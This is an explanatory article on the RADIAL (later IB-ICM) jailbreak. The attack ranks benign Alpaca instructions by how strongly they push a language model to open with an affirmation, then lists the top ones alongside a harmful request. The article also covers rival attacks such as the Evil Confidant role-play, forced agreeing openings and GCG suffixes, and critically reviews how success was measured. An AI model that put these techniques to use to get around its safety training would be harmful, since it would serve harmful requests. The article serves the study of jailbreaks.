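# RADIAL: a jailbreak built on language models' tendency to affirm

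## What RADIAL is and the ideas it builds on

RADIAL (ReAl-worlD Instructions-driven jAiLbreak) is a method for getting a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attacker puts the harmful request in a prompt with a few harmless tasks, such as writing a sentence that contains a simile. A scoring step picks these seemingly arbitrary tasks from thousands. Each has a high tendency score, meaning that on its own it inclines the model to agree rather than decline.

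Yanrui Du, Sendong Zhao, Ming Ma, Yuhan Chen and Bing Qin of Harbin Institute of Technology in China published the method in December 2023. Their paper, *Analyzing the Inherent Response Tendency of LLMs*, describes it as "amplifying the potential of LLMs to generate affirmation responses". An affirmation response is a general reply that agrees to help, such as "Sure, here's the information." The harmless tasks, or benign instructions, come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions for training models. The paper calls them "real-world instructions".

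### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the probability of a whole reply of *H* tokens after a prompt of *n* tokens is the product of the single steps:

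$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token therefore depends on the ones before it, including those the model has just written. A reply that starts with "Sure, here is" will usually continue quite differently from one that starts with "I cannot". Anyone who can read the probabilities can also work out how likely a model is to give a particular reply without having it write that reply, and RADIAL's scoring relies on this.

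Training on large amounts of internet text makes a language model fluent and gives it a lot of knowledge that its developers would rather it didn't share. Developers then use two methods to train the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers turn people's preferences between replies into a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

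The refusals tend to start with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. General replies like these are rejection responses, the opposite of the affirmation responses that RADIAL tries to produce.

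A jailbreak is an input written to get past a model's refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it a little more narrowly, as a modified version of a prompt the model would refuse, submitted in the hope of getting an answer to the original. The attacker in that paper has only a chat window and cannot see the model's internals. RADIAL's attacker needs more access, at least while scoring the benign instructions, because the scoring uses token probabilities, which a chat window does not normally show.

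### The premise: change the opening and the rest follows

RADIAL builds on the idea that a successful jailbreak turns a model's opening refusal into an opening agreement. Du and colleagues credit this idea to earlier work, including that of Wei and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues explained why this should work by what they call competing objectives. A safety-trained model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt might tell the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's". The model complies because the request looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless requests. Ordinary text that opens this way almost never goes on to refuse, so the model's training in prediction pushes it to continue with the answer. The effect depends on the wording of the opening. On 32 harmful prompts,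 OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% when the attack demanded an agreeing opening, but to only 6% when it demanded a plain "Hello!".

Stronger evidence came after RADIAL. Qi and colleagues found that the raw Llama-2-7B model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test instructions, but to only 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For raw Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few words of refusal were thus enough to make a model without safety training look about as safe as one with it. They also forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As the number of forced tokens grew, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

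Qi and colleagues then compared the trained and raw models token by token along harmful answers. The models' probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers three reasons for it. First, people tend to put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Second, the usual training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing as little as possible. Third, early tokens steer the rest, so changing the first few is the easiest way to make a reply safe. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still describes current models as shallowly aligned.

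This evidence supports the general premise, but RADIAL assumes more. The experiments concern how a model opens its reply to a harmful request, while the tendency score measures how inclined a model is to affirm when it sees a harmless instruction by itself. Du and colleagues add the hypothesis that this tendency carries over to a harmful request in the same prompt, which needs separate evidence.

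### Four earlier attacks

Du and colleagues compared RADIAL with four attacks from 2023. Three were handwritten, and Wei and colleagues had tested them.

Evil Confidant is a role-play prompt that tells the model to act as a remorseless, unethical confidant who ignores the developer's rules. It came from jailbreakchat.com, a website for sharing jailbreak prompts, and held first place in one of the site's rankings in April 2023.

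The attack described above uses only an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeing phrase, with no character or story.

The distraction attack buries the harmful request among unrelated, harmless writing tasks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a different weakness, mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. The model may therefore be able to follow an unusual prompt that it has never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea with new attacks that combine several older techniques. Of the four attacks, distraction looks most like RADIAL, which also surrounds a harmful request with harmless ones but differs in how the attacker chooses them.

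Wei and colleagues tried the handwritten attacks on their 32 prompts and labelled the replies themselves. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful, on-topic answer.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Agreeing first phrase | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Distraction | 44% | 47% | 25% |

The fourth attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, replaces the human author with a search. Zou and colleagues leave the harmful request as it is and append a string of tokens, the suffix. They fix a target opening that agrees and repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to…", and look for the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. Formally, they minimise the loss

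$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

where *x*\* is the target opening. At each step the program uses gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would alter the loss, to list promising replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It then tries a random batch of single replacements, keeps the best and starts again. A suffix can serve for many requests at once, and some carry over to models that the search never touched. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% against Claude.

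When designing GCG, Zou and colleagues considered targeting only the first token, "Sure". They decided against it because a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely, and the model would then tell a joke. Their target therefore repeats the harmful request. RADIAL's affirmation responses are deliberately general and don't mention any request, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model is leaning towards compliance or only towards cheerful phrases.

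### Two faults, and the gap RADIAL was meant to fill

Du and colleagues criticized both kinds of attack. Handwritten prompts take time to devise and transfer poorly between models. In the table, for example, Evil Confidant worked on two thirds of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none with the other two models. More elaborate handwritten prompts can also transfer poorly. The strongest prompt that Wei and colleagues built, which combined several tricks, succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, but on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that could not decode the scrambled text hiding the request.

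Searched suffixes have a different weakness: they are gibberish, and software can detect gibberish. The standard tool is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, computed its logarithm as the average, over the tokens of a prompt *X*, of the negative log probability of each token given those before it:

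$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})$$

Garbled text scores higher than fluent text. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any ordinary harmful request in their test set, so that the suffix, not the request, would trigger the filter. Across five models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the filter. When they changed the search to also favour readable suffixes, the attack soon stopped working.

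The filter also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts on average. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to discard, and saw more promise in passing flagged prompts on to other defences.

An attack written in normal prose avoids the problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's work to defend its Gemini models against instructions hidden in e-mails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

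RADIAL was an attempt to combine an automated procedure that can be repeated for each new model with a prompt made entirely of ordinary sentences. Like GCG, it needs the model's token probabilities, but it ranks sentences that people might type instead of searching for new strings. The prompt's readability helps against perplexity filters in particular, but it doesn't disguise the harmful request, which appears in plain words.

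### Three texts and two names

The method exists in three versions, the last under another name. The first version of *Analyzing the Inherent Response Tendency of LLMs* appeared online on 7 December 2023. It covered three models and described their leaning towards yes or no as a cognitive bias. The second version, dated 23 February 2024, covered five models, all open-source, and used the term "inherent response tendency". Its abstract also reports attacks with the harmful request in Chinese.

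The third text is *Investigating the Security Threat Arising from "Yes-No" Implicit Bias*, by Du, Zhao and colleagues, dated 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. They call the phenomenon "Yes-No" implicit bias and the attack Implicit Bias In-Context Manipulation, or IB-ICM.

The conference paper doesn't mention the name RADIAL or cite the preprint, so the link between the two is an inference. It is a safe one because both texts have the same five authors, nearly identical formulas, and the same results for three of the models. The 2025 paper also labels its measurements "inherent response tendency scores", which repeats part of the old title. A reader who searches for RADIAL by name will find the preprint and miss the peer-reviewed version.

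The argument changed along with the name. In the preprint, Du and colleagues present the attack first and use the tendency to explain it. In the conference paper, they begin with the tendency, which they set beside language models' better-known biases about gender and race, and use the attack to find out how much damage it can do. They also changed the tests, scoring benign instructions on four models and then trying the resulting prompts on five others. They dropped the Chinese requests and the distraction attack, which was the most similar to their own method among the original comparisons.

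The 2025 paper also criticises role play because specialised moderation models can often recognise such open manipulation. Du and colleagues argue that their own prompts are harder to catch because they contain none. They support this with perplexity measurements but report no test against a moderation model, which could flag the harmful request itself.

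## How RADIAL scores benign instructions and builds a prompt

RADIAL first scores the benign instructions without using any harmful request, so an attacker can reuse one ranking for any number of attacks on the same model.

### What goes into the score

Du and colleagues took 30,000 English instructions from Alpaca and wrote 20 short affirmation responses and 20 short rejection responses. They consider it an advantage of the method that it requires so little manual writing. Most of the affirmation responses open with "Certainly", "Of course" or "Sure". Eleven of the rejection responses open with "I" or "I'm", and the other nine with words such as "Unfortunately", "Regrettably" or "Sadly".

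The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities, which in practice requires a model that anyone can download. A program gives the model one benign instruction, then feeds it one of the 40 replies token by token. At each position, the program records the probability the model assigned to the reply's next token and the highest probability it assigned to any token. Scoring all 30,000 instructions with all 40 replies takes 1.2 million of these runs per model.

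### The formulas

Let *X* be the benign instruction and *a* an affirmation response with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. In the preprint, the program adds up the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and separately adds up the highest probabilities available at the same positions:

$$p_a=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid X,a_{1:i-1})\qquad p_a^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{y}P(y\mid X,a_{1:i-1})$$

Dividing the first sum by the second gives a number between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if every token in the reply was the model's own top choice. The program averages this quotient over the 20 affirmation responses to get *T*ₐ, does the same with the rejection responses to get *T*ᵣ, and divides one by the other:

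$$T_a=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\frac{p_{a_j}}{p_{a_j}^{*}}\qquad \text{Score}=\frac{T_a}{T_r}$$

In the conference paper, Du and colleagues divide at each token before they add:

$$p_a^{\text{rel}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(a_i\mid X,a_{1:i-1})}{\max_{y}P(y\mid X,a_{1:i-1})}$$

They changed the formula because raw probabilities at different positions do not share a common scale. The older formula gives more weight to positions where the model gives one token a very high probability, while the newer one gives every position the same maximum weight.

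The newer formula doesn't divide by the length of the reply. The rejection responses average 8.4 words and the affirmation responses 6.2, so the rejections have more terms to add up, which would push scores below 1 whichever way the model leans. The actual program may have corrected for this, since the example values in the paper all lie between 0 and 1, and a sum over a whole reply would normally be larger.

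### A small example

Both papers illustrate the calculation with an instruction to write a sentence containing a simile and a metaphor. The model's most likely first token is "the", with a probability of 0.21, while "sure" has a probability of 0.11 and "sorry" 0.09. Dividing by the highest probability gives 0.11 / 0.21 = 0.52 for the affirmation and 0.09 / 0.21 = 0.43 for the rejection. The score from the first token alone would be 1.22.

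To see what the rest of a reply does, suppose that each has two more tokens. The later numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Highest available | Quotient of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 0.11, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.80, 0.70 | 1.51 / 1.71 = 0.88 |
| Rejection | 0.09, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.21, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.29 / 1.51 = 0.85 |

The score is now 1.03, or 1.05 (2.38 / 2.26) with the 2025 formula. Either way, most of the lead that "sure" had over "sorry" is gone.

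Over all 40 replies, the simile instruction has an affirmation average of 0.64 and a rejection average of 0.57, for a score of 1.12. An instruction to describe the habits of a hummingbird has an affirmation average of 0.37 and a rejection average of 0.62, for a score of about 0.6. Across the four instructions in the illustration, the affirmation average ranges from 0.37 to 0.64 but the rejection average only from 0.57 to 0.63, so at least in these cases, the ranking depends almost entirely on how well the instruction fits an affirmative reply.

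### What the score measures

The criticisms of the formulas that follow are analysis. Du and colleagues did not test them.

Two of the problems are probably notation errors. Both papers write "argmax" in the divisor, which means the most likely token, but they need "max", the probability of that token. They also number the tokens of a reply from 0 but start their sums at 1. A program that followed this literally would skip "Sure" and "Sorry" and score only the stock phrases that follow. The illustrations in both papers include a score for the first token, so the actual program probably scored it too.

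The use of a sum is more serious, because a reply that the model would almost never begin can still score well. The reply's true probability is the product of its token probabilities, so one very unlikely token makes the whole reply very unlikely, but it barely lowers a sum. If the probability of "sure" in the table fell from 0.11 to 0.001, the product would shrink by a factor of 110, but the quotient would only drop from 0.88 to 0.82.

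A standard way to compare replies of different lengths without this problem is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives log-perplexity with the sign reversed (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021, *Surface Form Competition*). The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so an unlikely opening still lowers the average.

Dividing by the highest available probability helps less than it seems to. The model's only input before the first token is the instruction, so the maximum there is the same for all 40 replies. If the score used first tokens alone, the maximum would cancel when comparing two replies, and 0.52 / 0.43 is the same ratio as 0.11 / 0.09. The maxima differ only at later positions, after the program has forced the model into a particular reply.

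Those later tokens are often easy to predict. After "I'm sorry, but I", a language model will assign high probability to something like "can't" whatever the instruction was. Qi and colleagues note that continuing a refusal once it has begun is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already have learned before safety training. Most of each sum comes from these positions, so the score may partly measure how formulaic the 40 phrases are.

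Holtzman and colleagues correct for a related problem. A language model splits probability among different wordings of the same idea, so a rare wording scores lower than a common one even when both are right. They divide the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in. In multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, this picked the right answer more often than the uncorrected methods on most datasets. Applied to RADIAL, it would measure how much an instruction raises the probability of "Certainly, here's…" above its usual level.

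These faults distort the scores more than the ranking. RADIAL scores every instruction against the same 40 replies, so a formulaic phrase tends to shift all the scores together, and the attack uses only the ranking. Du and colleagues support the ranking with attacks in which top-ranked instructions worked better than random ones.

### Simpler measures of refusal

Other researchers have measured refusal using only the start of the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the log-odds of refusal, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal token. For Google's small Gemma 2B chat model, one such token was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones taken from Alpaca.

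The choice of opening matters because models begin their refusals in very uniform ways. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected replies from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. They found that 99.5% of its refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. If the models that RADIAL attacks are similar, the nine rejection responses that begin with words like "Regrettably" are poor indicators of whether those models would refuse.

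A probability reading also needs checking against what a model writes. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the option that Llama-2-7B-Chat favoured in its first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions differed from its written answer 51.4% of the time. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr ran such a check for refusals in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). They measured the probability of "I can't" as an opening and compared it with labelled replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When one refused and one answered prompt were picked at random, the refused prompt had the higher probability about 76% of the time. That is useful but far from perfect, even though "I can't" opened some 88% of the model's refusals. Du and colleagues report no comparison between the tendency score and the models' written replies to the benign instructions.

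### Why a score below 1 does not mean refusal

Most benign instructions score below 1, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model would rather refuse. The conference paper suggests otherwise by calling low scorers "no-biased instructions" that lead to "No" responses. The hummingbird instruction scores about 0.6, yet the illustration shows it with a friendly answer about hummingbirds. Only the harmful request next to it gets a refusal.

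The score compares two kinds of reply, but the model may be unlikely to give either because it usually just starts the task. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions from Epifantsev and colleagues, its most common first words were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports average first-token probabilities for Llama-3 8B Instruct. The most likely first token was "Here" (0.26) for harmless requests and "I" (0.95) for harmful ones. Refusals of harmless tasks are rare, and Habibi and colleagues found them for only 1.2% of the harmless prompts they tried.

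A score of 1 therefore does not mark the boundary between affirming and refusing. RADIAL's ratio can fall below 1 because the rejection phrases are more predictable once begun, or because the model tends to answer without any preamble. The log-odds measure does have a boundary at zero, where the chance of a refusal opening is even.

The form an answer naturally takes may also matter. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused and added multiple-choice options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The probability that the reply opened with "I" fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. Among harmless tasks, "Sure, here's…" suits a reply to a request to make something, while a factual answer more naturally starts with its subject. Some of what RADIAL scores as a tendency to affirm could be this difference between types of task.

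### How the scores are spread

The preprint charts the scores separately for three chat models: Baichuan2-7B and Baichuan2-13B, from the same developer, and ChatGLM2-6B. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each chart is roughly bell-shaped, with bars 0.05 apart. The table gives totals of the bars, and the counts near the cut-offs are approximate because a label could mark either edge of its bar.

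| Model | Tallest bar | Instructions at 1.00 or above | Instructions at 1.10 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.80 | 334 (1.3%) | 48 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.70 | 239 (0.9%) | 25 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.80 | 2,276 (8.6%) | 476 |

Each chart contains about 26,500 instructions, not 30,000, and Du and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They take the spread as evidence that models have an inherent response tendency, and suggest that it comes from imbalances in the training data. The spread alone is weak evidence, since almost any measurement would vary over thousands of different instructions. In the conference paper they add Vicuna-7B, a variant of Llama 2, whose scores resemble those of the other small models. They also guess that larger models may lean more towards rejection, based on the lower scores of a single larger model, Baichuan2-13B.

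The attack uses only the handful of highest-scoring instructions out of thousands. Quirks of a measure have the most influence at the extremes, so these instructions may rank so high partly because of chance or an odd fit with the 40 phrases.

### Building the prompt

The attacker goes down the ranking and skips any task that edits text, such as "Please translate the following sentence". If the prompt contains one of these tasks, the model tends to translate or rewrite the harmful request instead of answering it. The attacker judges which tasks to skip by their type, regardless of their score.

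RADIAL puts the remaining top instructions in a numbered list with the harmful request. With two instructions, items 1 and 2 are harmless tasks and item 3 is the harmful request. The prompt doesn't include instructions to play a character or open the response in a particular way.

Du and colleagues settled on two or four benign instructions by trial. Four generally worked better than two, but with six the models often failed to do each task accurately. The limit comes from how many tasks a model can handle at once, and the models tested were small. In the preprint's main experiment, the attacker tries each request twice, once with the top two instructions and once with the top four.

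The researchers also tried placing the harmful request at the front, in the middle and at the end. The end usually worked best, but the conference paper shows that the best combination of position and number of benign instructions varied by model. Baichuan2-7B and ChatGLM2-6B were most vulnerable to four instructions with the request last, Baichuan2-13B to two with the request last, and Vicuna-7B to two with the request in the middle. Finding the best layout for a new model therefore requires running trial attacks on it, so the procedure is less automatic than it might seem from the ranking.

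### One ranking for several models

The preprint lists the need for access to a model's internals as a limitation, and the conference paper offers a way around it. Besides ranking the instructions separately for each model, Du and colleagues rank them by their average score across several models. They then place the top four before the harmful request, whichever model they attack. An attacker can score instructions on models whose internals are accessible and try the resulting prompt on a closed model. GCG's universal suffixes rely on the same kind of transfer.

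Averaging raw scores gives models with a wider spread of scores more influence on which instructions rank highest. ChatGLM2-6B scored 476 instructions at about 1.10 or higher, while Baichuan2-13B scored only 25 that high. Averaging each instruction's rank would make the models' influence more equal.

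## Which models were tested and how often the attack succeeded

For their main experiment, Du and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a test collection that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. They put each request into RADIAL's numbered list, then repeated the experiment with the requests in Chinese.

The five open models in the preprint's second version have 6 to 13 billion parameters. Baichuan2-7B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM2-6B had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B had only instruction tuning.

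### How the researchers judged the replies

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the reply as a success. With 100 requests, each success adds one percentage point.

Du and colleagues measured success in two ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrases, such as "I apologize" or "illegal and unethical". In the other method, GPT-4 judges whether the reply contains harmful content. Keyword matching agreed with human judgments about 70% of the time and GPT-4 about 90%, so the GPT-4 figures deserve more weight.

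Even so, if all of GPT-4's errors went in the same direction, a success rate could be off by 10 points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that its language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. But it used a panel of judges and a more detailed scoring guide, so GPT-4 may not have had the same tendency.

Keyword matching can produce much larger errors because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase without answering the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 Vicuna-7B replies the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

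These experiments used GPT-4 only as a judge, not as a target. Promptfoo's *Real-World Instruction Jailbreak* (2023), an entry in a security company's database of attacks, listed it among the affected models. The August 2026 copy of the entry names only the five open models as affected but still lists GPT-4 among the models the paper evaluated.

### The preprint's results

The table shows the success rates for English requests, as judged by GPT-4. In the two-attempt column, a request counts as a success if either the two-instruction or the four-instruction prompt works. The GCG column shows results for a ready-made suffix that Zou and colleagues published.

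| Model | RADIAL, one attempt | RADIAL, two attempts | Ready-made GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 73% | 93% | 40% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 63% | 75% | 15% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 58% | 76% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Vicuna-7B | 49% | 57% | 27% |

With one attempt each, RADIAL's success rate was 22 to 48 percentage points higher than the suffix's on four models and two points lower on Mistral-7B. RADIAL did worst on the two models without human-feedback training, but with so few models, this could easily reflect some other difference between the models.

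Role play succeeded far more often on those two models. According to the results table, the Evil Confidant prompt succeeded on 99% of requests with Mistral-7B and 88% with Vicuna-7B. Du and colleagues swap the two figures in their discussion, but the table is probably right, because the 2025 conference paper also gives 88% for Vicuna-7B.

The two-attempt figures are not a fair match for the handwritten attacks, which got only one try per request. Nguyen and colleagues give the probability of at least one success in *K* independent attempts, each with probability *p*:

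$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works half the time would reach 75% with a second try, without becoming any more effective. Nguyen and colleagues found in experiments that the number and arrangement of tries could reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request led a science-fiction scenario by 32 points. When they changed both attacks to allow at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatched comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

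The one-attempt figures also somewhat overstate how often a single try would succeed. In the first version of the preprint, Du and colleagues describe them as the better of the two results for each model. To match them, an attacker would have to know in advance whether two or four benign instructions worked better on that model.

The first version also gives 83% instead of 93% for two attempts on Baichuan2-7B. The lower figure fits the other results better, although a later version would normally be the corrected one. The better prompt for Baichuan2-7B failed on 27 requests. A total of 93% would mean that the weaker prompt succeeded on 20 of those, or 74%, which is higher than the better prompt's success rate on all requests. A total of 83% would mean that the weaker prompt succeeded on 10 of them, or 37%. On the other four models, the weaker prompt succeeded on between 14% and 43% of the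 requests that the better prompt failed on.

When the harmful requests were in Chinese, the attack succeeded within two attempts on 83% of them for Baichuan2-7B, 59% for Baichuan2-13B and 68% for ChatGLM2-6B. These rates are 8 to 16 points lower than the English rates in the second version. However, if the correct English rate for Baichuan2-7B is 83%, that model's rate was the same in both languages.

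### The margin of error with 100 requests

A success rate measured on *N* requests has a standard error of

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where *p* is the rate. For a rate of 50% on 100 requests this is 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals calculated this way tend to be too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which also behaves sensibly when the rate is close to 0 or 100%.

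RADIAL's 73% success rate on Baichuan2-7B has a Wilson confidence interval of 64% to 81%. On Mistral-7B, RADIAL succeeded 31% of the time (23% to 41%) and the suffix attack 33% (25% to 43%), so these results don't show which attack works better on that model. RADIAL's leads over the suffix attack on the other four models are unlikely to be due to chance.

These calculations treat the requests as independent, but AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of 50 requests that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid duplicates. Du and colleagues don't explain in the conference paper how they chose their 100. If several of those are near-duplicates, the test provides less information than 100 distinct requests would, and the intervals should be wider than calculated.

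### The 2025 comparison with a tuned rival

The conference paper renamed RADIAL to IB-ICM and added a stronger version of GCG. Du and colleagues ran the GCG search separately against each target model, as they had always done with their own ranking. GPT-4 judged the results in every column of the table except the last.

| Attack | Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan2-13B | ChatGLM2-6B | Vicuna-7B | Average | Average by keyword matching |
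|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 9% | 4% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Evil Confidant | 64% | 90% | 10% | 88% | 63% | 30.75% |
| Agreeing first phrase | 71% | 40% | 37% | 96% | 61% | 29% |
| GCG, ready-made suffix | 40% | 15% | 35% | 27% | 29.25% | 39.75% |
| GCG, tuned to each model | 69% | 83% | 24% | 80% | 64% | 43% |
| IB-ICM, ranking for each model | 73% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 65% | 66.5% |
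| IB-ICM, shared ranking | 75% | 52% | 48% | 61% | 59% | 73.25% |

Tuning raised GCG's average from 29.25% to 64%, leaving IB-ICM only one point ahead. Most of IB-ICM's earlier lead came from comparing a method fitted to each model with a suffix that was not. The remaining one-point difference is well within the sampling error of roughly 6 points either way for these averages.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. IB-ICM led tuned GCG by 34 points on ChatGLM2-6B but trailed it by 20 on Baichuan2-13B and 14 on Vicuna-7B. Its main advantage was consistency. With a ranking for each model, its success rate never fell below 58%, while every other attack fell below 40% on at least one model.

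The whole row for the ready-made suffix matches the 2023 figures, as do IB-ICM's 73%, 63% and 58%. Du and colleagues probably reused the earlier results, so the matching cells don't confirm them a second time.

IB-ICM leads by more than 20 points under keyword matching, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that it reduces refusal phrases, as intended. However, fewer refusal phrases did not always mean more harmful answers. With the shared ranking on ChatGLM2-6B, keyword matching counted 79 successes and GPT-4 only 48, so at least 31 replies contained neither a listed refusal phrase nor content that GPT-4 considered harmful. When the attack demanded an agreeing first phrase from Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 counted 96 successes and keyword matching only 36. At least 60 replies judged harmful therefore also contained a listed phrase, as can happen when a model calls something "illegal and unethical"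 but still explains how to do it.

These percentages mean little outside their own experiment. Nguyen and colleagues also ran GCG against Vicuna-7B and found a success rate of 90% by keyword matching but 34% with their language-model judge. Du and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 48% by keyword matching and 80% with GPT-4. Even without an attack, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 30% and 24% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 5% and 4% in the conference paper. The two teams used different requests and judges, and perhaps different model settings.

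### Settings chosen for each model

For the version of IB-ICM with a separate ranking for each model, Du and colleagues tried six combinations of position and number of benign instructions and report the one that worked best on each model. They apparently chose it using the same 100 requests on which they report the success rate, since they mention no separate set.

This gives the method a small advantage from luck alone. If all six layouts had a true success rate of 50% and their results varied independently, the best of the six would still score about 56% on average. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because all the layouts were tried on the same requests. Retesting the best layout on new requests would remove this advantage.

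Some layouts may really be more effective, too. The attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 49% in the preprint to 66% in the conference paper, where the chosen layout put the harmful request in the middle. That change in position may explain much of the increase.

Reporting only the best setting is common in this field. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measure its effect by subtracting the average success rate across all settings from the best rate, then dividing by the best rate. A result of 0 means the setting made no difference, and a result near 1 means only one setting worked well. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts for another, the best of nine settings succeeded on 69% of requests with Mistral-7B. The average was 39.7%, so the result is 0.425.

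The shared-ranking version of IB-ICM avoids this problem because its layout is the same for every model. It averaged 59%, which is 6 points lower, though part of that difference comes from the change of ranking. Both this version and the ready-made suffix, which scored 29.25%, are general-purpose attacks, but the comparison may still favor IB-ICM. The shared ranking apparently averages scores from the same four models it attacks, whereas Zou and colleagues found the suffix in earlier experiments.

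### Models that played no part in the scoring

A better test of the shared ranking is how it does on models that did not contribute to it. Du and colleagues tried five, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which outsiders can use but not download. They write that they evaluated six models in all, but their tables cover nine. These are the results under GPT-4 judging:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
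|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 59% | 0% | 1% | 56% |
| Agreeing first phrase | 0% | 34% | 0% | 23% | 74% |
| IB-ICM, shared ranking | 10% | 29% | 9% | 25% | 18% |

IB-ICM's average success rate is 18.2%, less than a third of its average on the four scored models. Du and colleagues describe this as good generalization, comparable to that of carefully designed attacks. Evil Confidant averaged 23.2% and the agreeing first phrase 26.2%, though neither requires scoring.

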